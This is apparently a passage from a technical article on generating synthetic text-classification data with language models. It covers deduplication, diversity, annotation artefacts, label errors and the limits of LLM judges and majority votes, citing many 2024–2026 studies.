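The prompt can specify further details, known as attributes. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds to generate conversations with a travel chatbot. Topic attributes say what the conversation is about, such as a family of six or a hotel with free breakfast. Style attributes say how the customer writes, for example in polite questions, bare keywords, commands or slang with emojis. The researchers chose the topic dimensions by hand, had a model list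 possible values for each, and drew values at random. The telephone company could ask for one cancellation from a pensioner who writes in full sentences and another from a student who types four words in lower case.

The model then writes the text one word (strictly, one word fragment) at a time, choosing each at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the model favours the most likely words. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the probabilities for the next word are 0.70 for "cancel", 0.20 for "end" and 0.10 for "stop", a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and 2 changes them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Higher temperatures give more varied text but also more mistakes. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via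 Training Dynamics*, generated film reviews at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.2, but mostly had to use lower ones for sentences with grammatical tags, because the models otherwise broke the required format.

Next the company removes texts that don't fit their label and texts that nearly repeat another. A common measure of repetition is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words across both. "I want to cancel my broadband contract" and "I want to cancel my mobile contract" share six words out of eight, so their similarity is 0.75. "Please end my plan from Friday" shares only "my" with the first message, so their similarity is 1/12, or about 0.08. Lago and colleagues set the limit at 0.4, so they would have kept the third message and only one of the first two.

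Comparing every pair of texts in a large dataset takes too long, so they used MinHash. It puts all possible words into a random order and records which word of each text comes first in that order. The chance that this word is the same for two texts equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating the process with many random orders gives an estimate of the similarity. Texts with matching results are easy to look up.

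This step can discard most of the output. Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples as they needed to match the size of the human datasets they were imitating. Part of that loss came from the low temperatures used in the grammatical tasks, so a company generating ordinary messages might lose less.

The student trains on the remaining messages as it would on human-written ones. Once there are real customers, the test set should consist of their messages, because a generated test set would share the peculiarities of the training data.

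### Why one prompt keeps producing the same message

Separate calls with the same prompt all draw from the same probabilities, and each output is independent of the others. If the model has a 2% chance of answering the cancellation prompt with exactly "I'd like to cancel my contract, please," it will write that sentence about 100 times in 5,000 calls. If it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of writing as a widow closing her late husband's account, the expected number of such messages is 0.25, and there is a 78% chance that the dataset will contain none.

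Real customers lead different lives, but the prompt describes only what all cancellations have in common, and the model fills in the rest with whatever is most typical. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes generated text as converging on the most common patterns, with less variance than natural text. It warns that models trained on such text overfit, meaning that they learn the details of the training set too closely and do worse on new text.

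Current models still repeat themselves. In *Invent a Dataset*, Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) asked several models for a set of medical questions and answers. When they repeated the same request for a single example, a score for diversity of meaning fell to 0.03 or less for every model. The score was highest when each request asked for as many examples as would fit into one reply, probably because the model can then take account of what it has already written.

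Even with this better method, between 6% and 19% of the questions and requests that the models wrote were exact copies of others. These figures are averages over eight kinds of dataset, and the models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The full datasets probably contained more copies, because Singh and colleagues counted them within random samples of 2,000, which would miss most of the copies in a set of 20,000. Larger datasets were not usually more varied. As they grew from 2,000 to 20,000 examples, diversity fell by 15% for Claude Opus 5 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and stayed level for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

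The researchers work for Adaption, which offers a competing data generator, and they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Their finding that Adaption's product does better therefore needs independent confirmation. The collapse under repeated requests is a more credible finding, because it comes from comparing each model with itself.

Random attributes help because they change the prompt, and so change the probabilities of what the model writes. In *Privasis* (2026), a large collection of invented private records, diversity of meaning dropped sharply when the type and format of each record were not specified, even though a later step still revised the records to make them more diverse.

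However, attributes don't guarantee a realistic mix. Several groups, including East Asian and Hispanic people, made up a smaller share of the invented people in *Privasis* than of real populations. Using more than one generator also helps, but *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) combined several models with varied prompts to write online comments and still found human diversity difficult to replicate.

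### How generated text compares with human text

Generated text compares best with human-written text when the student needs only a few examples. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, had Llama 3 70B write examples in 11 languages for tasks such as identifying the topic of a sentence or what someone wants from a voice assistant. They trained the same multilingual student on generated and on human-written examples, 20 times for each amount of data. The student was about equally accurate with either source up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, human examples kept improving it, while generated ones helped less and less. At 400 examples, training on human data gave higher accuracy, by up to 10 percentage points in languages with little or moderate text available for training, such as Welsh and Swahili, and by up to 5 points in English and German.

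Training on generated text also failed more often, leaving a student that was less accurate than guessing. Pecher and colleagues helped the generator by putting ten real examples into each prompt, but they did nothing to encourage variety, which may explain part of the gap.

They also found that the student often did better than the model that had written its training data. When trained on all the generated examples, the student was on average 13 points more accurate than the generator in low-resource languages and 5 to 6 points more accurate in English and German. Students trained on model-assigned labels usually end up close to their teacher. Here, however, the generator, Llama, saw ten real examples when it wrote and none when it classified, so the student benefited indirectly from human data that Llama did not have as a classifier. Writing a clear example of a category may also be easier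 than classifying an unclear one. The advantage disappeared on the easiest task, telling positive from negative text, where the student trailed the generator by 5 points in English and German.

*The Parrot Dilemma* (Møller, Pera and colleagues, 2024) compared human-labelled data with data generated by GPT-4 and Llama 2 on ten social science tasks. Human-labelled data gave equal or better results on all ten, although generated examples helped with rare classes.

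In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) used eight datasets for checking claims against a passage or answering questions about one. They replaced more and more of the human examples with ones GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kind of passage, keeping each training set the same size. On almost every dataset, replacing up to 90% of the examples reduced performance only slightly, and replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. In training sets of 5,000, including just 125 human examples (2.5%) reliably improved performance over wholly generated data. The pattern was the same when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples.

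They also estimated what a human example is worth. For each dataset they trained students on increasing amounts of generated data and fitted the curve

performance = a + b × ln(number of generated examples)

On such a curve, every doubling of the data brings the same gain, so each further gain takes more data than the last. Ashok and May then added 200 human examples and read off the curve how many generated ones would have given the same result. On WANLI, a set of difficult sentence pairs, the average was about 17,700, so each human example was worth about 88 generated ones and would have been the better buy at less than 88 times the price. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, performance had already levelled off and the median was only 237. These figures depend on the shape of the curve, especially where it extends far beyond the data, and on one dataset of questions about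 fairy tales the average was more than 280,000. Ashok and May advise against taking such numbers literally.

A few human examples can therefore rescue a generated dataset, but adding generated examples to human data may not help. In Kurniawan and colleagues' cybersecurity experiment, adding many model-labelled tweets to the expert-labelled ones usually made the student worse.

Lago and colleagues found much larger gaps on a harder task. They had small open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, write film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. After training on human-written reviews, RoBERTa classified 58.1% of real reviews correctly, compared with about 20% for guessing. After training on the generated reviews, its median accuracy across 24 combinations of generator and prompt was 40%, and its best was 44%.

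Part of this gap probably reflects the peculiarities of one dataset. The same students also classified Yelp reviews of shops and restaurants, which did not closely resemble either the human or the generated training data. On the Yelp reviews, the student trained on human reviews scored 57.1% and the median student trained on generated reviews scored 46%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 11.

To see what the generated reviews lacked, Lago and colleagues recorded, after each pass over the training data, the probability that the student gave to each example's correct label. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. Examples with high variability are ambiguous, while those with low variability are easy if their confidence is high and hard if it is low. Most of the generated datasets were easier than the human ones, both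 for film reviews and for a task on emotions in tweets.

The reviews suggest why. One generated review with the top label explicitly recommends the film. A real one with the same label begins "holofcener rejects patent solutions to dramatize life's messiness", and a student model has to learn much more about how critics write to classify it as praise. Asking the models for ambiguous reviews made no consistent difference.

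Easy generated reviews were also less useful than easy human ones. When the researchers trained only on the third of examples with the highest confidence, human reviews still gave 56.5%, nearly as much as the full set, while the four generated datasets they tried gave between 17.6% and 38.6%.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, produced seven versions of a story dataset, giving the generator longer lists of topics to make the stories more diverse. Students trained on the more diverse versions made better predictions on real stories, but they all did worse than a student trained on real stories. The generated stories also moved further from the real ones as diversity rose, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them increasing from 2.5 to 3.0.

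Ashok and May similarly found that their generated claims contained fewer duplicates than the human ones (5.5% against 20% on FEVER), but student models trained on them performed worse. The generated examples also took more of their wording from the source passage, while people tended to rephrase it. Neither counting duplicates nor checking labels would have revealed this difference.

### Words that give away the answer

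An artefact is a surface feature that lets a classifier predict the label without doing the task. The clearest cases come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the hypothesis "There are two women outdoors" follows, "Two women are swimming in a pool" contradicts it, and "Two friends are enjoying a holiday" may or may not be true. The right label depends on both sentences, since the hypothesis about the pool could well follow from a premise about a swimming lesson. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than guessing, which is right about 34% of the time.

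Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained such a classifier on SNLI, a widely used dataset for which crowd workers had written the hypotheses. It got 67% right. The workers wrote quickly and fell into habits. To contradict a premise, they often used "nobody" or had someone sleeping, which rules out most other activities. To write something that might be true, they added a detail such as "tall" or "sad".

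In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions written for SNLI's crowd workers and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained two classifiers, Naive Bayes (which only counts words) and BERT, on SNLI's human-written hypotheses without the premises. Naive Bayes scored 0.64 on SNLI's own test hypotheses and 0.82 on those written by GPT-4. BERT scored 0.72 and 0.88.

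The classifiers had learned the habits of human crowd workers, and with those habits they predicted GPT-4's labels more accurately than those of other crowd workers. GPT-4 may have seen SNLI during training, but it wasn't copying the dataset, since its sentences shared few words with the human ones for the same premises. BERT classifiers trained on a model's own hypotheses were even more accurate, at 86% to 96%.

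Proebsting and Poliak's *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), an extended version of the study, lists the words that most often reveal a label. At least 80% of the hypotheses containing each word had the label shown for it.

| Label | Crowd workers | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | humans, least, activity | person, outdoors, individuals | person, people, standing |
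| May be true | tall, sad, first | friends, enjoying, couple | someone, trying, fun |
| Contradicts | sleeping, nobody, couch | swimming, pool, reading | celebrity, actually, cat |

The models relied on a much smaller set of stock words and phrases than the crowd did. "Sleeping", the most common giveaway word in the crowd's contradictions, appeared in about 3% of them. "Swimming" appeared in about a third of GPT-4's contradictions, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times. Using only ten words, a Naive Bayes classifier labeled over 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly, but it barely beat guessing on the human-written ones.

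Some of the words that gave away the label came from the instructions, which paired a sample premise about two dogs in a field with the contradiction "The pets are sitting on a couch." "Sitting" and "couch" became two of Mistral's most common signs of a contradiction. "Couch" is also on the crowd workers' list, so the example seems to have influenced them too.

Reviewing the labels would not reveal any of this. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 sentence pairs from each dataset and agreed with slightly more of GPT-4's labels (94.3%) than SNLI's (92.7%).

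Artefacts inflate test scores when the test set contains them too. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into the pairs their hypothesis-only classifier got right and the pairs it got wrong. One of the best systems of the time, which saw both sentences, scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mainly in the other two classes, so it becomes a sign of those instead. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing such words across the labels.

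The telephone company has no premise to hide, but it can make the same kind of word list. For each word, it calculates what share of the generated messages containing that word belong to each category. It then reads through the most common words with a share above 80% in any one category. It would expect "bill" to indicate billing. But if "loyal" indicates a cancellation, because the model has opened thousands of cancellation messages with "I've been a loyal customer for years", the student model will learn to rely on that word and will miss the customer who writes "cancel it".

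### A student that recognises the model's style

A word list won't reveal an artefact of overall style. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam and Booking.com looked for this kind of artefact in travel conversations written by a model. The task was to identify what the customer wanted at each turn, such as booking a hotel or finding a flight. They used two datasets of real conversations, one from a company's trip-planning service with 11 categories and a public one with 19. GPT-4.1-mini generated training data for both from the category definitions alone, and a second model filtered out turns that didn't seem to fit their label. The researchers trained two small student models, Llama 3.2 1B and DistilRoBERTa, on either human or generated data and tested them on the human datasets. The table gives their accuracy.

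| Dataset and student | Human training data | Generated training data |
|---|---|---|
| Company, Llama | 84.3% | 76.5% |
| Company, DistilRoBERTa | 85.1% | 73.5% |
| Public, Llama | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Public, DistilRoBERTa | 92.8% | 83.2% |

With Llama as the student, training on generated data gave 90.7% of the accuracy of training on human data for the company's conversations and 93.3% for the public ones. Those percentages understate the practical difference. On the company's data, Llama's error rate rose from 15.7% to 23.5%, so about 50% more customers would end up in the wrong place. On the public data, DistilRoBERTa's error rate more than doubled.

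The generated data did improve Llama's macro-F1, which counts every category equally. It was 0.788 with generated data and 0.728 with human data. More than half of the company's human examples belonged to a single category, and four categories had fewer than 35 examples each. The generated set was also about eight times as large, so this result shows what a company can gain by generating plenty of text for its rare categories, but doesn't show that each generated example was better. DistilRoBERTa's macro-F1 was lower with generated data.

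Using human examples for the common categories and generated ones for the rest can make a model worse at recognizing the rest. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested an arrangement of this kind with two categories that had only generated examples. The average F1 for those two was 0.84 when all the other categories in the training set were generated too, and 0.38 when the others contained human text.

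The model wrote the examples for those two categories both times, so the fall must have come from the change in the other categories. Once those all contained human writing, the student could pick out the two generated categories by the model's style, without learning what the messages meant. Real customers who wanted one of those two things didn't write like the model, so the student put many of their messages into other categories.

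A company would create this situation if it launched a new product and added one generated category to its existing human dataset. Møller and colleagues found that generated examples helped rare classes, but they added those examples to human data instead of replacing it. The telephone company can reduce the risk by including some generated messages in every category, and some real ones in the new category as soon as they arrive. Neither study tested that remedy directly.

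Another defence is to vary the style. The researchers generated 1,000 conversations with each of four kinds of prompt and trained both students on each set. The table again shows accuracy, but without filtering.

| Attributes in the prompt | Company, Llama | Company, DistilRoBERTa | Public, Llama | Public, DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 63.4% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Topic | 71.5% | 59.5% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
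| Style | 75.1% | 66.2% | 78.1% | 81.3% |
| Topic and style | 72.2% | 67.1% | 77.4% | 78.5% |

Varying the style gave better results than varying the topic in all four columns, and DistilRoBERTa did worse with varied topics than with no attributes. Topic attributes mostly changed names and numbers, such as the destination or the size of the party, and a student model can recognise a hotel booking without those. Style attributes showed it different ways people ask for the same thing. The experiment covered only one generator and one kind of task, and topics might matter more where the categories are topics.

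Varying the style of the generated text helped most on the company's data, where it raised Llama's accuracy by 9 points, compared with 3 on the public dataset. The company's customers came from many regions and educational backgrounds, whereas a limited number of trained crowd workers typically write public datasets. The model's unvaried text also shared more phrasing with the public conversations than with the company's. A good result on a public dataset may therefore overstate how well generated text will work with real customers.

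Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also tried correcting the style afterwards. They had a language model rewrite real customers' messages in its own words, then trained a small model to turn the rewritten versions back into the originals. This restyler could then make generated text look more human. On the company's data, the better version raised Llama's accuracy from 66.0% to 71.2% but lowered DistilRoBERTa's. Putting the style into the prompt had brought Llama to 75.1%. Training a restyler also requires real conversations, which a company without customers doesn't have.

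Restyling sometimes also changed the meaning. One version of the restyler changed what the customer was asking for in about 7% of cases, according to the language model that checked the labels. At the telephone company, a restyler might shorten "Could you tell me what it costs to cancel?" to "cancel", which turns a question about fees into a request to cancel. The message would keep its original label, so the company would have to check the labels again after restyling.

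## Factual errors, wrong labels and the automatic checks that catch them

Checking every generated message by hand costs about as much as labelling real ones, so programs and other models do much of the checking. How well they do it depends on the type of error.

### What can be wrong with a record

A generated text may not express its declared label, the one its prompt asked for. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) had a model write university course reviews to fit labels such as "interest: positive", which name an aspect of the course and the reviewer's feeling about it. One review from their trials was meant to be positive about interest and negative about accessibility. The invented reviewer complains about the course's online platform and admits to taking the course mostly because it fitted a timetable,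 so the label for interest is wrong.

The same review is also missing a label for the usability of the course's software, which is one of the listed aspects and the main subject of the complaint. The prompt specified trouble with the platform only as a background detail, so the declared labels don't include usability. Because training treats a missing label as a "no", a student model would learn from this review that complaints about the platform are not about software.

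In question-and-answer data, the recorded answer can be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a test item about the fraction 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5), which equals 29/19. All four answers recorded as better misstate the fraction as 1 + 2/3 + 4/5, which equals 37/15, but still give 29/19 as the result. The answer recorded as worse states the fraction correctly. A program that compared only the final results would have missed the error.

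A question can also have a second correct answer that the answer key leaves out. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates research questions that begin by describing something the reader has to identify. Some descriptions fitted more than one thing, some contained invented facts, and some answers were out of date.

Models also invent categories. *Zero-MELO* (2026) asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the small gestures in video clips, using only names from a list. Their replies included "Touching forehead" and "Adjusting tie", which were not on the list.

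A false claim in fluent prose is probably the hardest error to notice. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted in generated medical answers. Five were wrong, though none was an outright fabrication. Two answers gave the threshold for a rapid heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another presented a Class IIa recommendation as the stronger Class I.

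People make factual errors too. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, expert reviewers found them in 6% of the model-written exam questions and 4% of the human-written ones.

### When the task itself is unclear

Some apparent errors come from ambiguous texts or gaps in the guidelines, which a better model can't remove. Xu and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's error is of this kind. They gave the model's instructions to two further people and compared the error rates. If the model makes a certain kind of error on a share m of the texts, and people make it on a share h, then:

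error due to the task = m × h ÷ (h + m)

The rest of m is attributed to the model. With m = 20% and h = 10%, the task accounts for 6.7 percentage points and the model for 13.3. Xu and colleagues applied the formula separately to near misses, such as a 3 instead of a 2 on a rating scale, and to errors of two or more levels.

On four educational tasks, such as rating how grammatical a learner's sentence is, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5. Most of the improvement came from a drop in the model's own errors, while the part due to the task changed by less than one percentage point. However, much of that stability comes from the formula itself. If a better model cut its error rate m from 30% to 20% while the human error rate h stayed at 10%, the task's part would fall only from 7.5% to 6.7%, regardless of what caused the errors. The formula also uses only error rates, so its result would be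 the same even if the people and the model had made errors on entirely different texts.

Nakamura and colleagues have better evidence because they compared individual texts. In the political science studies they repeated, models disagreed with human coders mainly on texts that the humans also disagreed about. The 13 models also disagreed with each other much more on those texts. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find gaps in the codebook. An automatic check can flag these texts, but it can't supply the correct label.

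### Checks on form

In the first check in a pipeline, an ordinary program, with no language model, confirms that each record is complete, follows the required format and has a label from the list. The prompts for *Zero-MELO* required exact names, yet between 0.8% and 7.9% of the clips, depending on the model and the dataset, received at least one name not on the list. Comparing each name with the list finds all of these errors.

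The invalid labels then need repair. In *Bridging the Domain Divide*, Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026) had language models divide medical notes into sections. The models did well on obstetrics notes, but only after the researchers corrected section headings the models had made up. Repair can also introduce mistakes. For example, one reply in the gesture experiment was just "Touch", which could stand for several gestures.

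Programs can also check some facts. *DRBENCHER* proposes rerunning the calculation behind each answer with current data, which would catch outdated answers. It also proposes searching a database for anything else that fits the description, which would catch questions with more than one correct answer.

A label can be valid and still be wrong. Aperstein and Apartsin had GPT-5.2 label 1,000 of their generated reviews, using an output format that allowed only the listed aspects. Every reply was valid, but the best of four prompts reached a micro-F1 of only 0.25, partly because the declared labels were unreliable.

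### A second model that labels blind

Another check is to have a second model label each text without seeing the first label, then look more closely at the records where the two labels differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used several models in this way and rechecked every multiple-choice question on which at most one model agreed with the answer key. The recheck found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The key was correct for the other flagged questions. Some of these were hard, and some depended on an image or another question.

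*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* lists 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the reference. Some contain real errors, such as a miscopied fraction, but others are pairs of equally correct answers that differ only in formatting. A disagreement is therefore better used to send a record to a person for review than to change its label automatically.

Disagreement between models can still work well as a warning of possible errors. In the cardiology study, experts found errors in 27.3% of the accepted claims that a second model had disputed, and in 2.2% of a random sample of accepted claims. With 100 claims and five errors in all, those percentages must be 3 of 11 and 2 of 89, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

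Blind relabelling misses every error that the checking model repeats. It can also miss a second correct answer, because the model may happen to choose the recorded one. *QuArch* (2025), a set of questions on computer architecture, therefore asked a model directly whether each question had only one correct option, and people verified the questions that passed.

### A vote among 21 judges

A vote among several models should catch some of the errors that a single checker repeats. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) tested this at Amazon in *SynthAVE*, using 12,726 generated product records in four languages. Each record pairs a product description with a claim about the product. The label is "correct" if the description supports the claim, "incorrect" if it contradicts the claim, and "unknown" if it does neither. For a laptop stand described as having a "silver finish", the colour silver is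 correct, black is incorrect and a weight of 1.2 kg is unknown. The generator wrote each record from a label chosen in advance.

Seven models from different companies, each with three prompts, made up a panel of 21 judges. Their majority vote matched the generator's label on 11,310 records, and the researchers accepted those labels. An expert chose the labels for the other 1,416. The generator's labels differed from the resulting reference labels on 946 records, an accuracy of 92.6%. The panel's vote corrected 786 of these errors and raised accuracy to 95.0%.

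Those numbers imply that the panel also did harm. If it had corrected 786 of the 946 errors and changed nothing else, 160 errors would have remained and accuracy would have been 98.7%. An accuracy of 95.0% means about 630 errors, which is the number Scarinci and colleagues list in an appendix. The other 470 must be records on which the generator was right and the vote was wrong. The 1,416 disputed records then divide up exactly:

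| Effect of following the vote | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label becomes right | 786 | 56% |
| A right label becomes wrong | 470 | 33% |
| A wrong label becomes a different wrong label | 160 | 11% |

The appendix also shows that the vote would have spoiled between 3.0% and 4.6% of the correct labels, depending on the language. These shares again add up to about 470 records. Scarinci and colleagues report that the panel is right 98.0% of the time when it flags a bad label, but 946 of 1,416 is only 67%, the figure they themselves use to estimate the dataset's quality.

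The panel corrected 83% of the wrong labels and made only 4% of the right ones wrong, but there were more than twelve times as many right labels as wrong ones. At these rates, a vote improves a dataset only if more than about 4.6% of its labels are already wrong. On labels that were 98% accurate, this panel would have more than doubled the number of errors.

In 235 of its 630 errors, the panel wrongly accepted a claim. For example, one description of a wall clock did not mention an alarm, but the panel marked the claim that the clock had no alarm as correct instead of "unknown".

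The published dataset avoids the 470 new errors because the expert decided the disputed records. The remaining errors are in records that both the generator and the panel got wrong. A researcher on the project checked 400 of the accepted records and overturned 12, none of which the judges had agreed on unanimously. From this, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the accepted labels are wrong and that the published labels are 97.9% accurate. The accuracy figure assumes that the one expert who settled the disputes was always right.

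The same hidden errors lower the earlier accuracy figures from 92.6% to 90.5% for the generator and, by the same reasoning, from 95.0% to about 93% for the panel.

### Errors that models share

Suppose three labellers choose between two labels and each gets 90% of texts right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, because all three are right on 72.9% of texts (0.9³) and exactly two are right on 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as each labeller alone. In a case in between, where the three share a single judgment on 40% of texts and judge the rest independently, the correlation between any two labellers' errors is 0.4.

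| Correlation of errors | Majority right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 97.2% | 73.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 94.3% | 83.8% | 95.2% |
| 1 (fully shared) | 90.0% | 100% | 90.0% |

As the correlation rises, the labellers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. Anyone who sees only the third column might think the bottom row is the best result.

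Measured correlations are close to the middle row. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, for 1,000 pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and c is the correlation:

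effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

For the nine models, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.39 = 2.6. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model was 71.8% accurate. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

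Those error rates are high partly because the texts were difficult. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included pairs that had divided them, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings. But shared difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the real vote and an independent one in Kohli's simulations.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on questions with definite answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options seem plausible to everyone. But a vote among models fails in the same way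 whether their shared errors come from shared training data or from a plausible wrong option.

Kim and colleagues also found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same company or share an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies, so better models may not solve the problem. The models probably learn from much of the same public text, including its mistakes.

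Two studies from October 2026 found that language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote among 15 models was only 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two models that graded answers to riddles shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, so close agreement with people doesn't rule out shared errors.

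Language models' forecasts may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. However, an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so this figure is weaker evidence about labelling.

The Amazon panel's vote beat its best single judge by about three points, so it seems to be an exception. But the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The comparison also favours the vote because the reference label on the 11,310 accepted records is the majority's label by definition, so a judge who correctly disagreed with the majority counts as wrong.

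Using different models helps more than using different prompts. In the Amazon data, errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts to the same model and at 0.34 between models. Three judges from three companies were 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

Some pairs of models give the same wrong answers far less often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one of them was wrong. The rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs. A low rate can also mean that one model is much better than the other, so a company choosing a checker also needs each model's error rate.

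Labels on which all the models agree also need expert checks. In Akasukpe and colleagues' study of company accounts, analysts labelled only the pairs on which three models disagreed, so they could not find errors that all three models made.

### A faithfulness score as a filter

The last check scores how well each record's text supports its declared labels and keeps only the high-scoring records. Aperstein and Apartsin tested such a filter on 10,000 generated course reviews. For each review, they drew one to three of 20 aspects, such as workload and pacing, and a sentiment for each. GPT-5 nano then wrote the reviews to match, at a total cost of about 44 cents.

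The declared labels were often wrong. GPT-5.2, instructed to be strict, checked 250 reviews and found the declared aspect in the text 77% of the time, but with the declared sentiment only 42% of the time. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, then scored all 10,000 reviews by the share of their labels that the text supported. About 37% scored 1 (all labels supported) and 22% scored 0 (none supported).

To compare this kind of audit with human judgment, the researchers took real reviews with human labels and planted errors in copies of the labels, either by reversing a sentiment or by adding an aspect the review didn't mention. The auditing model accepted 69% of the genuine labels and rejected 89% of the reversed ones and 87% of the added ones. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.56. A Gemini model, from a different company than the generator, reached 0.62, so the agreement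 doesn't depend on the auditor and the generator being related.

Errors planted in human-written text may be easier to spot than those a generator makes itself, so three annotators also checked 300 of the generated reviews. At least two of the three found the declared aspect in the text 79% of the time in the quarter with the highest audit scores, and 55% of the time in the lowest quarter. The score is informative, but even in the best-scoring reviews, most annotators did not find about a fifth of the declared aspects.

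Aperstein and Apartsin then trained BERT eight times on each of several different parts of the corpus and tested it on real student feedback. Sentiment error is the average squared error on a scale from −1 to 1, so lower is better. Balanced accuracy measures how well the model detects which aspects a review mentions, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Generated reviews used | Number | Sentiment error | Balanced accuracy |
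|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring half | 5,000 | 0.356 | 0.584 |
| Random half | 5,000 | 0.411 | 0.585 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.351 | 0.580 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 2,500 | 0.710 | 0.522 |

The lowest-scoring reviews were clearly bad training data. Training on the best-scoring half gave better sentiment results than training on a random half, but no better than training on the full corpus, so filtering mainly saved training time. Filtering made no difference to aspect detection, except that training on the lowest-scoring quarter gave worse results.

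The filter can't find missing labels, because the auditing model checks only the declared ones. The annotators also checked only those, so nobody knows how many of the 10,000 reviews lack a label they should have. A filter also passes on its model's biases. *The LLM Data Auditor* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of quality measures for generated data, describes this as a general problem. This filter's auditing model tended to reject correct labels on very short comments. At the telephone company, such a filter might remove "cancel it" and keep long, explicit messages, which are already too common in generated data.

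BERT reached an average micro-F1 of 0.402 on 2,829 real reviews when trained only on generated ones, counting the nine aspects that both label schemes covered. It reached 0.767 when trained on about 2,000 real reviews and tested on others from the same collection. The claim that generated data recovers about half of the performance comes from the ratio of these two scores, which is 52%. On a second collection of real feedback, the ratio was 60%.

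BERT did learn something from the generated labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the reviews and trained BERT again, its micro-F1 on generated test reviews fell from 0.276 to 0.182, about the score from marking every aspect as present in every review.

Generated reviews helped most when combined with a few real ones. After training on the generated corpus, BERT reached 0.59 with 100 real reviews, about the same as with 250 real reviews and no generated ones. With all the real reviews, the generated corpus raised the score by less than two points, from 0.767 to 0.784, a difference that could be due to chance.

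## Model-written instructions, answers and preference judgments

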